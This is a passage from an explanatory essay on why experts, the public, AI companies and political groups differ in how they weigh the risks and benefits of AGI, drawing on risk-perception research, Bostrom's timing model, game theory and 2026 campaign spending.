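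There was less evidence about policymakers. Salvaggio relied mainly on a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. In it, AGI first meant a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and later meant systems that can replace people in demanding jobs. The conversation illustrates how loosely people in government can use the term, but it doesn't show how many officials expected AGI soon.

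Later surveys partly support the article's claim, since national security practitioners expected AGI earlier than most broad groups of experts. But safety leaders, who are familiar with the research, gave almost the same date. Officials who listen to these leaders could therefore expect AGI soon without having been misled by company marketing.

The claim that policymakers *act* as if AGI were imminent is even weaker. The American government's most forceful step in 2026 was to block Anthropic's models because they were skilled at hacking. An official could have supported that decision while believing AGI was a century away.

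## Benefit, dread and the level of risk people accept

Two people can know the same facts about AGI, agree on how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. They may expect different benefits, fear catastrophe to different degrees, or disagree about whether anyone has the right to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose Ana and Ruth both think building AGI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and will otherwise go well. Ana's son has an incurable disease, and she hopes AGI will find a cure. Ruth is content with her life and expects little from AGI beyond better software.

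Let B be the value a person puts on success and −L the value they put on catastrophe, with zero for never building AGI. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0

which is the same as

p < B / (B + L)

If success brings a benefit B and catastrophe a loss L, the highest risk worth accepting is B / (B + L). If two sisters, Ana and Ruth, both value catastrophe at −99 and Ana values success at 11, her threshold is 11/110, or 10%. Ruth values success at 1, so her threshold is 1/100, or 1%. At a risk of 5%, Ana expects an average gain of 5.5 and would build AGI, while Ruth expects an average loss of 4 and would refuse.

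Ana would still build if she thought the risk was 8%, and Ruth would still refuse if she thought it was 2%. The person who sees more danger can therefore be keener to go ahead, so a survey that asks only for probabilities can't show who wants to stop. Differences in B probably explain part of the gap between AI experts and the public, since Pew found that experts expected far greater benefits.

The highest risk a person would accept also implies how they weigh catastrophe against success. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1% is treating catastrophe as 99 times as bad as success is good. For someone who would accept at most 20%, it is four times as bad. The limits that national security practitioners set ranged from below 1% to 20% or more. If they reasoned this way, some of them give catastrophe at least 25 times as much weight, relative to success, as others in their profession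 do.

The model does not account for people who think no benefit could justify risking human extinction. Their threshold is zero, however large B is. The model also leaves out who gains and who loses. A planner who gave the sisters equal weight would average their values for success to get 6. The joint threshold would then be 6/105, or about 5.7%, so the planner would build at a risk of 5%. Ruth would face a danger she had refused, and the main reason would be to give Ana's son a chance of a cure.

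Economists often take the planner's position. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk entirely. Those are sensible questions for a government, but the answers don't settle whether the planner may act without Ruth's consent, or whether she has a right not to face the risk at all.

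### Dread, unfamiliarity and choice

Few people decide what to fear by calculating expected values. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and generating electricity with estimates of their benefits, and concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

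*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) soon re-examined Starr's results. An obvious weakness of his method is that people may live with a danger because they don't know about it or can't afford to move away, in which case their behaviour doesn't show that they accept it.

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly to rate many hazards on a range of characteristics. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews these surveys, in which most of the variation in ratings fell along two dimensions. The first was dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. The second was unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to do its damage and poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted government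 to regulate it.

In the best-known of these studies, three groups of lay people and a group of risk experts ranked 30 activities and technologies, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Business and civic club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard. League members and students also thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year, yet they ranked it first because they feared a disaster. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what makes something risky rather than how many people it kills. For this reason, *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, argues that lay judgments are not simply irrational. Lay people also consider whether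 anyone can control a hazard and whether it threatens future generations.

Personal benefit matters too. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) notes that the public considers medical X-rays less risky, and nuclear power more risky, than radiation experts do. A patient gets a diagnosis from an X-ray, while someone living near a nuclear plant may see no direct benefit.

Later researchers questioned parts of this work. The expert group had only 15 members, and in 2001 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright argued that such studies had rarely separated expertise from differences in age, sex and education. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that the two dimensions predict average ratings well but individual ratings much less well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) again found dimensions of dread and unfamiliarity, but for half of the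 hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. People may therefore object to having a risk imposed on them even when they don't especially dread it.

AGI seems likely to score high on all of these characteristics. It could be catastrophic, it does not yet exist, and the scientists who understand it best disagree about it. Nobody could opt out of the consequences, and most American voters doubt that humans would stay in control of AI smarter than themselves. Today's chatbots are almost the opposite, because people choose to use them, find them useful and can stop at any time. Someone could therefore use a chatbot every day and still dread AGI the way Slovic's students dreaded nuclear power.

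In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied Slovic's approach to AI in an updated version of their German study. Each person rated 15 of the scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The public and the academics agreed fairly well about AI diagnosing illness and about criminals using AI, but disagreed more about AI deciding court cases or making political decisions. The disagreement may be partly about imposed risk, since in both cases a machine would have power over people who hadn't chosen it. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not ask about dread or choice directly.

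Brauner and colleagues also note that people who consider a technology useful tend to think it safe, a pattern earlier researchers had found for many technologies. In real life, Ana's hope for a cure would probably lower her estimate of the danger, so she and Ruth would be unlikely to agree on 5%. Similarly, AI experts' enthusiasm could partly explain their lower estimates of harm.

Three online experiments count against dread as the main explanation for the public's fear of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran them with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, participants worried more about present problems such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings about extinction did not reduce their concern about present problems.

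If dread alone drove concern, extinction should have come first, as nuclear power did for the students. Perhaps many participants found extinction too unlikely to worry about. Dread may therefore be a better explanation of why people who take AGI seriously want strict limits on it than of what worries most people about AI.

### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but very few want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. But most also thought the United States needed to develop AI to stay competitive, and expected it to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

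The sisters could only choose between building AGI and never building it. Slowing down is a third option, and it appeals to people who think today's risk is too high but expect more safety research to bring it below their threshold. They would still get most of the benefits, but later.

However, most respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The country can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is large enough or China slows down as well. CBS did not ask which goal respondents would give up if they had to choose.

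People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, but the survey can't show why. Fear for jobs may make people fear AI in general, or people who already dislike AI may more readily believe that it will destroy jobs. A third factor, such as a general wariness of new technology, could also produce both opinions.

An earlier survey, by CBS News (2026) in March, found that people who wouldn't let AI manage their money or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it for analysis. This gives some support to the idea of a general attitude toward AI, since views about taxis and military analysis seem unlikely to cause each other.

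Fear for jobs doesn't always come with general pessimism, either. In May, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe that it would create economic gains for everyone. To find out how fear for jobs affects people's other views, researchers would need to change the job expectations of a randomly chosen group and then ask about those views.

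### Values and gender

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers another explanation of why people weigh the same risk differently. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept claims about danger that fit their group's values. He and his colleagues place people on two scales, one from favouring clear social ranks to favouring equality, and the other from putting the individual first to putting the community first. Someone who admires private enterprise may resist evidence that an industry is dangerous because accepting it would invite regulation, while someone who thinks industry causes inequality may readily accept the same evidence.

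In 2012 Kahan's team tested whether ignorance explains disagreement about climate change, in a study of about 1,500 American adults. The people with the best grasp of science and numbers were the most divided by their values, though they should have agreed the most if ignorance were the cause. A similar result for AI would mean that explaining the technology could push Americans further apart.

It is unclear whether AI divides people in this way. CBS found in September 2026 that views did not closely follow age or party. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was advancing too fast. But a few weeks after the CBS survey, the poll in the Los Angeles Times found that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast.

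Those polls recruited people differently, so the change may not be real. Party is also a crude substitute for Kahan's scales.

The poll in the Los Angeles Times found clearer differences in what people wanted from AI policy. Republicans were more likely to rate economic growth and competing with countries such as China as highly important, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. In the model, these priorities affect which outcomes people count in B and which in L. Members of both parties mostly agreed on keeping AI under human control.

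Women tend to see more risk in technology, including AI, than men do. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white American men rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and people of other ethnic groups did. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who saw very little risk in any of the hazards. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more trusting of authority.

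A biological explanation is unlikely, because men of other ethnic groups gave ratings much closer to women's. Social position is a better explanation, since people with more power and income get more of the benefits of technology and suffer fewer of its harms. Kahan's team later reported that the difference was concentrated among men with hierarchical and individualist values, who often gained status from the riskier activities.

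Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk* describes a recent survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada by Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and colleagues. They found that women were more sceptical than men about AI in the workplace, and that women's greater aversion to risk in general and greater exposure to the risks of AI at work both helped to explain why.

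The team also ran an experiment that varied the chance that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As that chance fell, women's support for companies adopting AI dropped more sharply than men's. According to Northeastern University (2026), women were more sceptical than men only when the economic outcome was uncertain. So expectations about jobs affect support for workplace AI, which a correlation like the one CBS found couldn't establish. The experiment didn't test whether they also affect fear of AGI.

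Worry about AI also predicts use better for women than for men. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combined concern about AI's effects on mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs into one measure, then compared it with digital skills, education and occupation as predictors of frequent personal use. Among young adults, the measure ranked second for women and fifth for men. This doesn't show that worry reduces women's use, since having little experience of AI may itself cause worry.

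Women hold fewer than one in four AI jobs worldwide, according to Euronews (2026). The people who decide how much risk to take with AI are therefore mostly men, who on average see less risk in it than women do. But sex accounts for only about a sixth of the gap in optimism about AI that Pew found between experts and the public.

### Consent and the cost of delay

Some people who object to AGI think nobody has the right to expose all of humanity to a chance of death without asking, largely regardless of how the gains and losses add up. Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy have both compared building AGI to Russian roulette, and on this view the worst part is that the players are pointing the gun at everyone else. Similarly, a doctor may not perform an operation that a patient refuses, even if the doctor is sure it would lengthen the patient's life.

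Taken strictly, this principle would forbid driving and flying, which put pedestrians and people on the ground at some risk without their permission. Most people accept these risks because they are tiny and nearly everyone both imposes them and benefits from others doing so. A defender of the consent argument can therefore limit it to large risks that a few people impose on the rest. The argument would still apply to AGI at a 5% chance of catastrophe, but it is hard to say exactly how low the chance would have to be for it to stop applying.

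The main reply is that waiting also kills people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might be able to prevent many of these deaths. He therefore prefers to compare building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that to about 1,400 years. If p is the risk of extinction, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. In the terms used for Ana and Ruth, B is the 1,360 extra years and L is the 40 years that people would lose.

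The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be a third, which is still far above what most people would accept.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. If they can cut the risk by a tenth every year, a year's delay when the risk is 20% lowers it by two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes that year. Launching at the start of the year would have had a 20% chance of killing them anyway, so the expected loss of life from the delay is about 2% of the population.

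The gain and the loss are then about equal, and under Bostrom's basic formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching immediately if it starts at 10%.

In more elaborate versions of the model, it is better to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most by studying the finished system. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

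Delay harms some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old will probably live through a nine-year wait for a safer launch, but many 80-year-olds won't. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Waiting therefore also harms people who may not have agreed to it.

Bostrom acknowledges that the paper counts only people who are alive now. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count too. He also lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

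The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead* that the paper argues for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair description of the paper's main argument, but its model does recommend long delays when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes moderate progress.

The way the model adds up years of life is a more serious problem. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. The same arithmetic would then favor a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% lived for another 1,400 years, because the average across everyone would be 56 years. Almost nobody would find that acceptable. The model favors it because, like the planner who averages the two sisters' values, it ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people.

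People also care about more than how long they live. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. A defender of the paper agreed but replied that people also want their parents to live, and that this is a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

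The surgery comparison works less well as an answer to the consent argument, because a patient who agrees to heart surgery risks only their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom's supporters can reply that someone who blocks the launch also decides for everyone, including people who will die waiting. Many moral philosophers think killing people is morally different from failing to save them, and if they are right, the two decisions are not equivalent. Others reject that distinction and think the number of deaths matters more than how they come about.

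A government might try to get consent by putting AGI development to a vote. If Americans voted to go ahead, they could claim to have accepted the risk for themselves, although those who voted against it would bear the risk too. People in Kenya or Peru would face the same danger without having had a vote.

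## Money, careers and rivalry

The people who decide how fast to build AGI also stand to profit from it, so critics often explain the industry's attitude to risk as self-interest. That term covers at least three mechanisms. Working in the industry may change what people believe about the danger. People who were never worried may be more likely to join it. Or people who believe AGI is dangerous may build it anyway, because they expect a rival to build it if they don't.

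| Mechanism | Beliefs about the danger | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Change after people gain a stake | The same people grow calmer once they join a company, mostly on subjects that affect their employer |
| Selection | Differ before the job starts | Students who later join companies are already calmer than their classmates |
| Rivalry | Need not differ at all | Companies slow down once they are confident that their rivals will too |

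Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. An engineer with shares in an AI company might read two papers, one arguing that advanced AI will be easy to control and the other arguing that it won't. She accepts the reassuring paper after a quick read and spends an evening looking for mistakes in the other. She finds some, but she would have found some in the first paper too if she had looked as hard. She has been honest throughout, yet her opinion has moved towards the view that is better for her shares. The same thing can happen to a safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being real.

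### Researchers in companies and universities

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, company and university researchers gave the same median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5%. If working for a company made people less worried, the company figure should be lower. Company researchers were only slightly more hopeful, giving a median 12.75% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely well, compared with 10% among university researchers.

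That is weaker evidence against a large effect than it seems. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% and still differ. "Industry" also covered companies of every kind, and a researcher who improves a retailer's recommendations has a much smaller stake in AGI than someone at OpenAI.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives mixed evidence of motivated reasoning among company researchers. Their stronger belief that the public worries too much fits that explanation, as does the fact that almost none of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2% in universities. But they were slightly more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%), which is also an awkward subject for their employers.

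Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at a leading AI company. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that automation, while university researchers more often expected major obstacles. Most of the interviewees who expressed little concern were academics.

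The people with the most money at stake were, if anything, more alarmed. Motivated reasoning is still possible, because staff have an interest in believing their company's product will be powerful, and some of the sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Universities have incentives too. One academic said that raising self-improving AI at a university could make a person look like a crackpot, while company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it.

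Another interviewee thought company staff were more confident because they had watched many predictions of failure turn out wrong. That would make the difference a matter of knowledge rather than self-interest, and interviews can't separate the two. The sample was also small, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. A better test would follow the same researchers as they move from university to a company, but nobody seems to have done that.

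### What technology founders wanted in 2017

The most careful attempt to separate the influence of self-interest from that of earlier values is about company founders and does not mention AGI. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed 691 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017 and analysed the answers of American citizens and residents. They also surveyed political donors and the public, and asked everyone to choose among four combinations of policies.

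| Group | Tax the wealthy for social programmes, but don't regulate business tightly | Do both | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 60% | 18% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 21% | 3% | 75% |
| Millionaires in the public | 30% | 32% | 29% |

(Few people in any group chose tight regulation without redistribution.)

Self-interest could explain why technology founders opposed regulation, but not why 83% of them supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. To test whether founders were protecting their own industry, researchers asked half of the founders and half of the members of the public they surveyed whether it was fair for Uber to raise its prices when demand was high. They asked the other half of each group the same question about florists on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's prices were fair and 96%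 thought the florists' were. Most of the public thought the florists were being unfair. Few technology founders have a stake in the price of flowers, so they were probably applying a general belief about markets.

The team also asked whether government regulation of an industry "does more harm than good", and varied the industry. Founders' agreement was 0.78 points higher for technology than for finance on a four-point scale. The gap was half as large among ordinary Democrats, which suggests that founders were acting out of self-interest, but it was also 0.78 among Democratic donors, most of whom had less reason to protect the technology industry.

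Broockman and colleagues also surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students were less supportive of regulation than biology students, though both groups were liberal on most other issues. This suggests that part of the founders' outlook came before their wealth. However, the researchers accept that the careers students expected may have influenced their views. Broockman told Stanford Graduate School of Business that self-interest surely explains some of the founders' views.

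The questions covered taxis, drones, florists' prices and the right to fire workers. A founder who opposes regulation in those areas might still want strict rules on a technology that could kill everyone. But if the results carry over to AI, many technology leaders would distrust its regulation even if they had no financial stake in it.

### Who joins and who leaves

Career choices can make people who work on AI less worried about AGI than other people, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students are worried about AGI. If 5% of the worried students and 10% of the rest go to work on AI, the field gains 15 worried people and 70 others. About 18% of the entrants are worried, compared with 30% of all the students.

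Sorting can also concentrate worried people in AI companies. If 300 of 1,000 students are worried about AGI, and a company with a well-known safety team hires 10% of them and 4% of the rest, it gains 30 worried people and 28 others. More than half of its recruits are then worried, and its staff might express more alarm in a survey than a university department would.

Resignations can also lower the share of worried employees. If 30 of a company's 100 employees are worried about AGI, and half of those 30 resign while everyone else stays, 15 of the remaining 85 are worried, or about 18%. The share would be the same if those who resigned had never joined, so a staff survey could not show whether worried people had stayed away or left.

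Some evidence suggests that sorting happens early. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Very few of the students can have had a financial stake in AI. But not all of them were heading for technical careers, and the polls were a year apart.

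Beliefs about AGI also influence where people work and perhaps what they study. Interviewees at leading companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join those companies. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or disempowerment instead of 5%, perhaps because worried people spend more time on the subject.

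### Why worried rivals keep building

Rivalry can explain why someone who publicly warns of extinction would go on building AGI, which neither motivated reasoning nor selection explains. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, must each choose to slow down or race. The table scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Alder's score first.

| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
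| **Alder slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch slows down, Alder scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Alder does better by racing in both cases, and so does Birch. So they both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This can happen even if neither company's leaders are greedy. Alder's leaders may rate racing alone a 4 because they think they are more careful than Birch and want the safer company to reach AGI first. Birch's leaders may reason the same way.

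Suppose the leaders of both companies come to fear AGI so much that racing alone is worth only 2.5 to them. Each would now slow down if it were sure the other would. If Alder thinks there is a probability q that Birch will keep its word, slowing down is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q to Alder, and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q. Slowing down is better only when q is above two thirds.

Two companies that would both rather slow down can still race because they don't trust each other enough. Convincing executives of the danger helps, but they also need a way to check on their rivals. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance with limits on AI would be "a nightmare". Verification may get harder, since 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves.

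This is roughly the position of lab leaders who ask the whole industry to slow down while their own companies keep building. They also compete for money. One interviewee, a startup founder, said that holding back a model is expensive for a company that must raise another $20 billion every year.

The same table applies to two governments that each fear falling behind. Their problem is harder because companies in one country can ask their government to enforce a limit on all of them, but no authority can enforce one on both the United States and China.

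In reality the players choose repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. There are also more than two players, and a single holdout can spoil a deal. Some of them chose to enter the race. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were concerned that OpenAI was losing its focus on safety. The new company became another rival to OpenAI.

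Rivalry is also a convenient excuse, since a company racing for profit would say that its competitors left it no choice. A company's reaction to binding rules is one way to test that claim. If it is racing only because its rivals are, it should welcome a law that slows them all down.

### Campaign money in 2026

In the 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry paid for campaigns both for and against tighter rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the elections to industry-aligned super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections.

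Leading the Future and its rival, Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name), spent the most. The figures below come from the Los Angeles Times, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, at the national level only | Stricter oversight |
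| Main known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that these groups are independent of them. Anthropic barred the nonprofit it funds from spending that money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

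The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for and against him, out of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, although his side spent $15 million and the other side $8 million, according to NDTV Profit.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate isn't evidence that its money worked better. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. But Democrats did well across the country that year, and some of the group's winners would have won without its support.

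Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to these races, and suggests that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. They may also have thought that advertisements matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote. In a late exception, a group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

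Technology money also went to other political efforts. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to put $65 million into groups working on state elections. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the elections, but he has many political interests besides AI. The cryptocurrency industry's main fund, whose methods Leading the Future copied, spent $166 million.

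Anthropic's support for stricter rules is what one would expect from a company caught in the race that Alder and Birch face, but also from one that already spends heavily on safety and wants its competitors to have the same costs. Brockman's position is harder to explain by rivalry alone. In November he joined Altman in proposing limits on how capable AI may become, after helping to fund a campaign for light regulation. He could reply that one national rule would treat every American company alike, while state laws would not. But the rule would also have to be strict enough to slow them down, and Leading the Future didn't ask for that.

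### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the leaders of AI companies don't believe their own warnings. One argument is that the warnings are advertising, because saying that a product could overpower humanity implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Another is that companies want to shape regulation, since a large company can afford licences and audits that would ruin a small one. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, which would have suited OpenAI if the rules had kept newcomers out.

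The timing of some warnings supports the critics. Anthropic called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It delayed training for only six weeks, and outsiders couldn't verify the delay.

Several facts count against the idea that marketing explains the warnings. De Garis was giving such warnings in 1990, long before there were AGI companies to promote. University and company researchers gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction. Hinton left Google before he began to warn, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. OpenAI also says it lost ground to competitors by pausing some of its training, though that is the company's own account.

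The warnings also seem to be poor advertising outside the investment world. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen, who thinks the companies underestimated public hostility to systems that they say will automate jobs and "maybe kill us all". By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Even Leading the Future kept AI out of some of its advertisements. This weakens the advertising argument but doesn't refute it, because a warning can repel voters and still attract investors.

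A company may have mixed motives, and a warning that serves its interests may still be true. How much the warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the company would be to issue it even if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is very dangerous, and that a company would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The warning should then raise the listener's estimate only to about 27%, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48).

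Suppose an employee would resign in protest 5% of the time if AGI were very dangerous and 1% of the time if it were not. Hearing of one such resignation should raise the same 20% estimate of that danger to about 56%. These figures are invented, and a real listener would have to allow for the thousands of employees who stayed. But the example shows why a warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives up a job to make it than when it might help to sell shares.

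## Whom each group trusts and takes its views from

Most people have never trained an AI model or met the executives of companies that do, so they cannot judge for themselves whether a warning about AGI is sincere, let alone correct. Many political scientists have concluded that people take their opinions on such unfamiliar questions from leaders they trust.

### How people borrow opinions

The American political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of this theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people don't have finished opinions. They remember scattered things they have heard, and they answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. People who follow politics more closely have heard more. Whether people accept a claim depends partly on who made it, because they seldom know enough to judge the claim itself. Political scientists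 call a signal from a trusted leader or party an elite cue.

Zaller expected that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely would move towards the leaders' view, whatever their own party. When leaders disagree, he expected these people to move furthest apart. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support the war early on, but they divided once leaders did.

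Suppose warnings about AGI reach 80% of people who follow the news closely and 20% of people who don't, and half of those who hear a warning accept it. Then 40% of attentive people and 10% of inattentive people become alarmed, in both parties. Now suppose the Republican leader calls the danger a hoax. Attentive Republicans hear this too, and only one in ten of those who heard the warning still accepts it, so 8% of attentive Republicans are alarmed. Inattentive Republicans miss the rebuttal, so 10% of them still become alarmed. The parties then differ by 32 points among attentive people and don't differ among inattentive people.

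These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where a party split should appear first. Pollsters could look for it by comparing the gap between Democrats and Republicans who follow AI news with the gap between those who don't.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

Leaders disagree about AGI, but not neatly along party lines. On 15 September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Future of Life Institute event in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people filled the room. The other speakers included two Republican members of Congress, a Democratic senator, the president of a teachers' union and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare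 common ground*.

Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI is dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly, but on little else. Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules (Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). He also hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty. Bannon wants Trump to act without Congress, stop the exchange of chips and knowledge with China, and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Bannon's plan would make China much less likely to cooperate, which Sanders's plan requires.

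A conservative commentator in TheBlaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* shared nearly all of Sanders's fears about AI but, as an advocate of limited government, expected to disagree with him about solutions. If other conservatives feel the same way, the parties could agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do.

Republican voters who trust their party's politicians have been hearing different positions on AI from them. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax the day before the assembly, although his tone softened within weeks. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted a need for guardrails but told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, according to Responsible Statecraft.

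Zaller's theory would therefore predict a moderate gap between the parties, with many Republicans disagreeing with Trump's view. The polls roughly fit this prediction. A third of Republicans in an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). The table adds party figures from that poll and three others, including one by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

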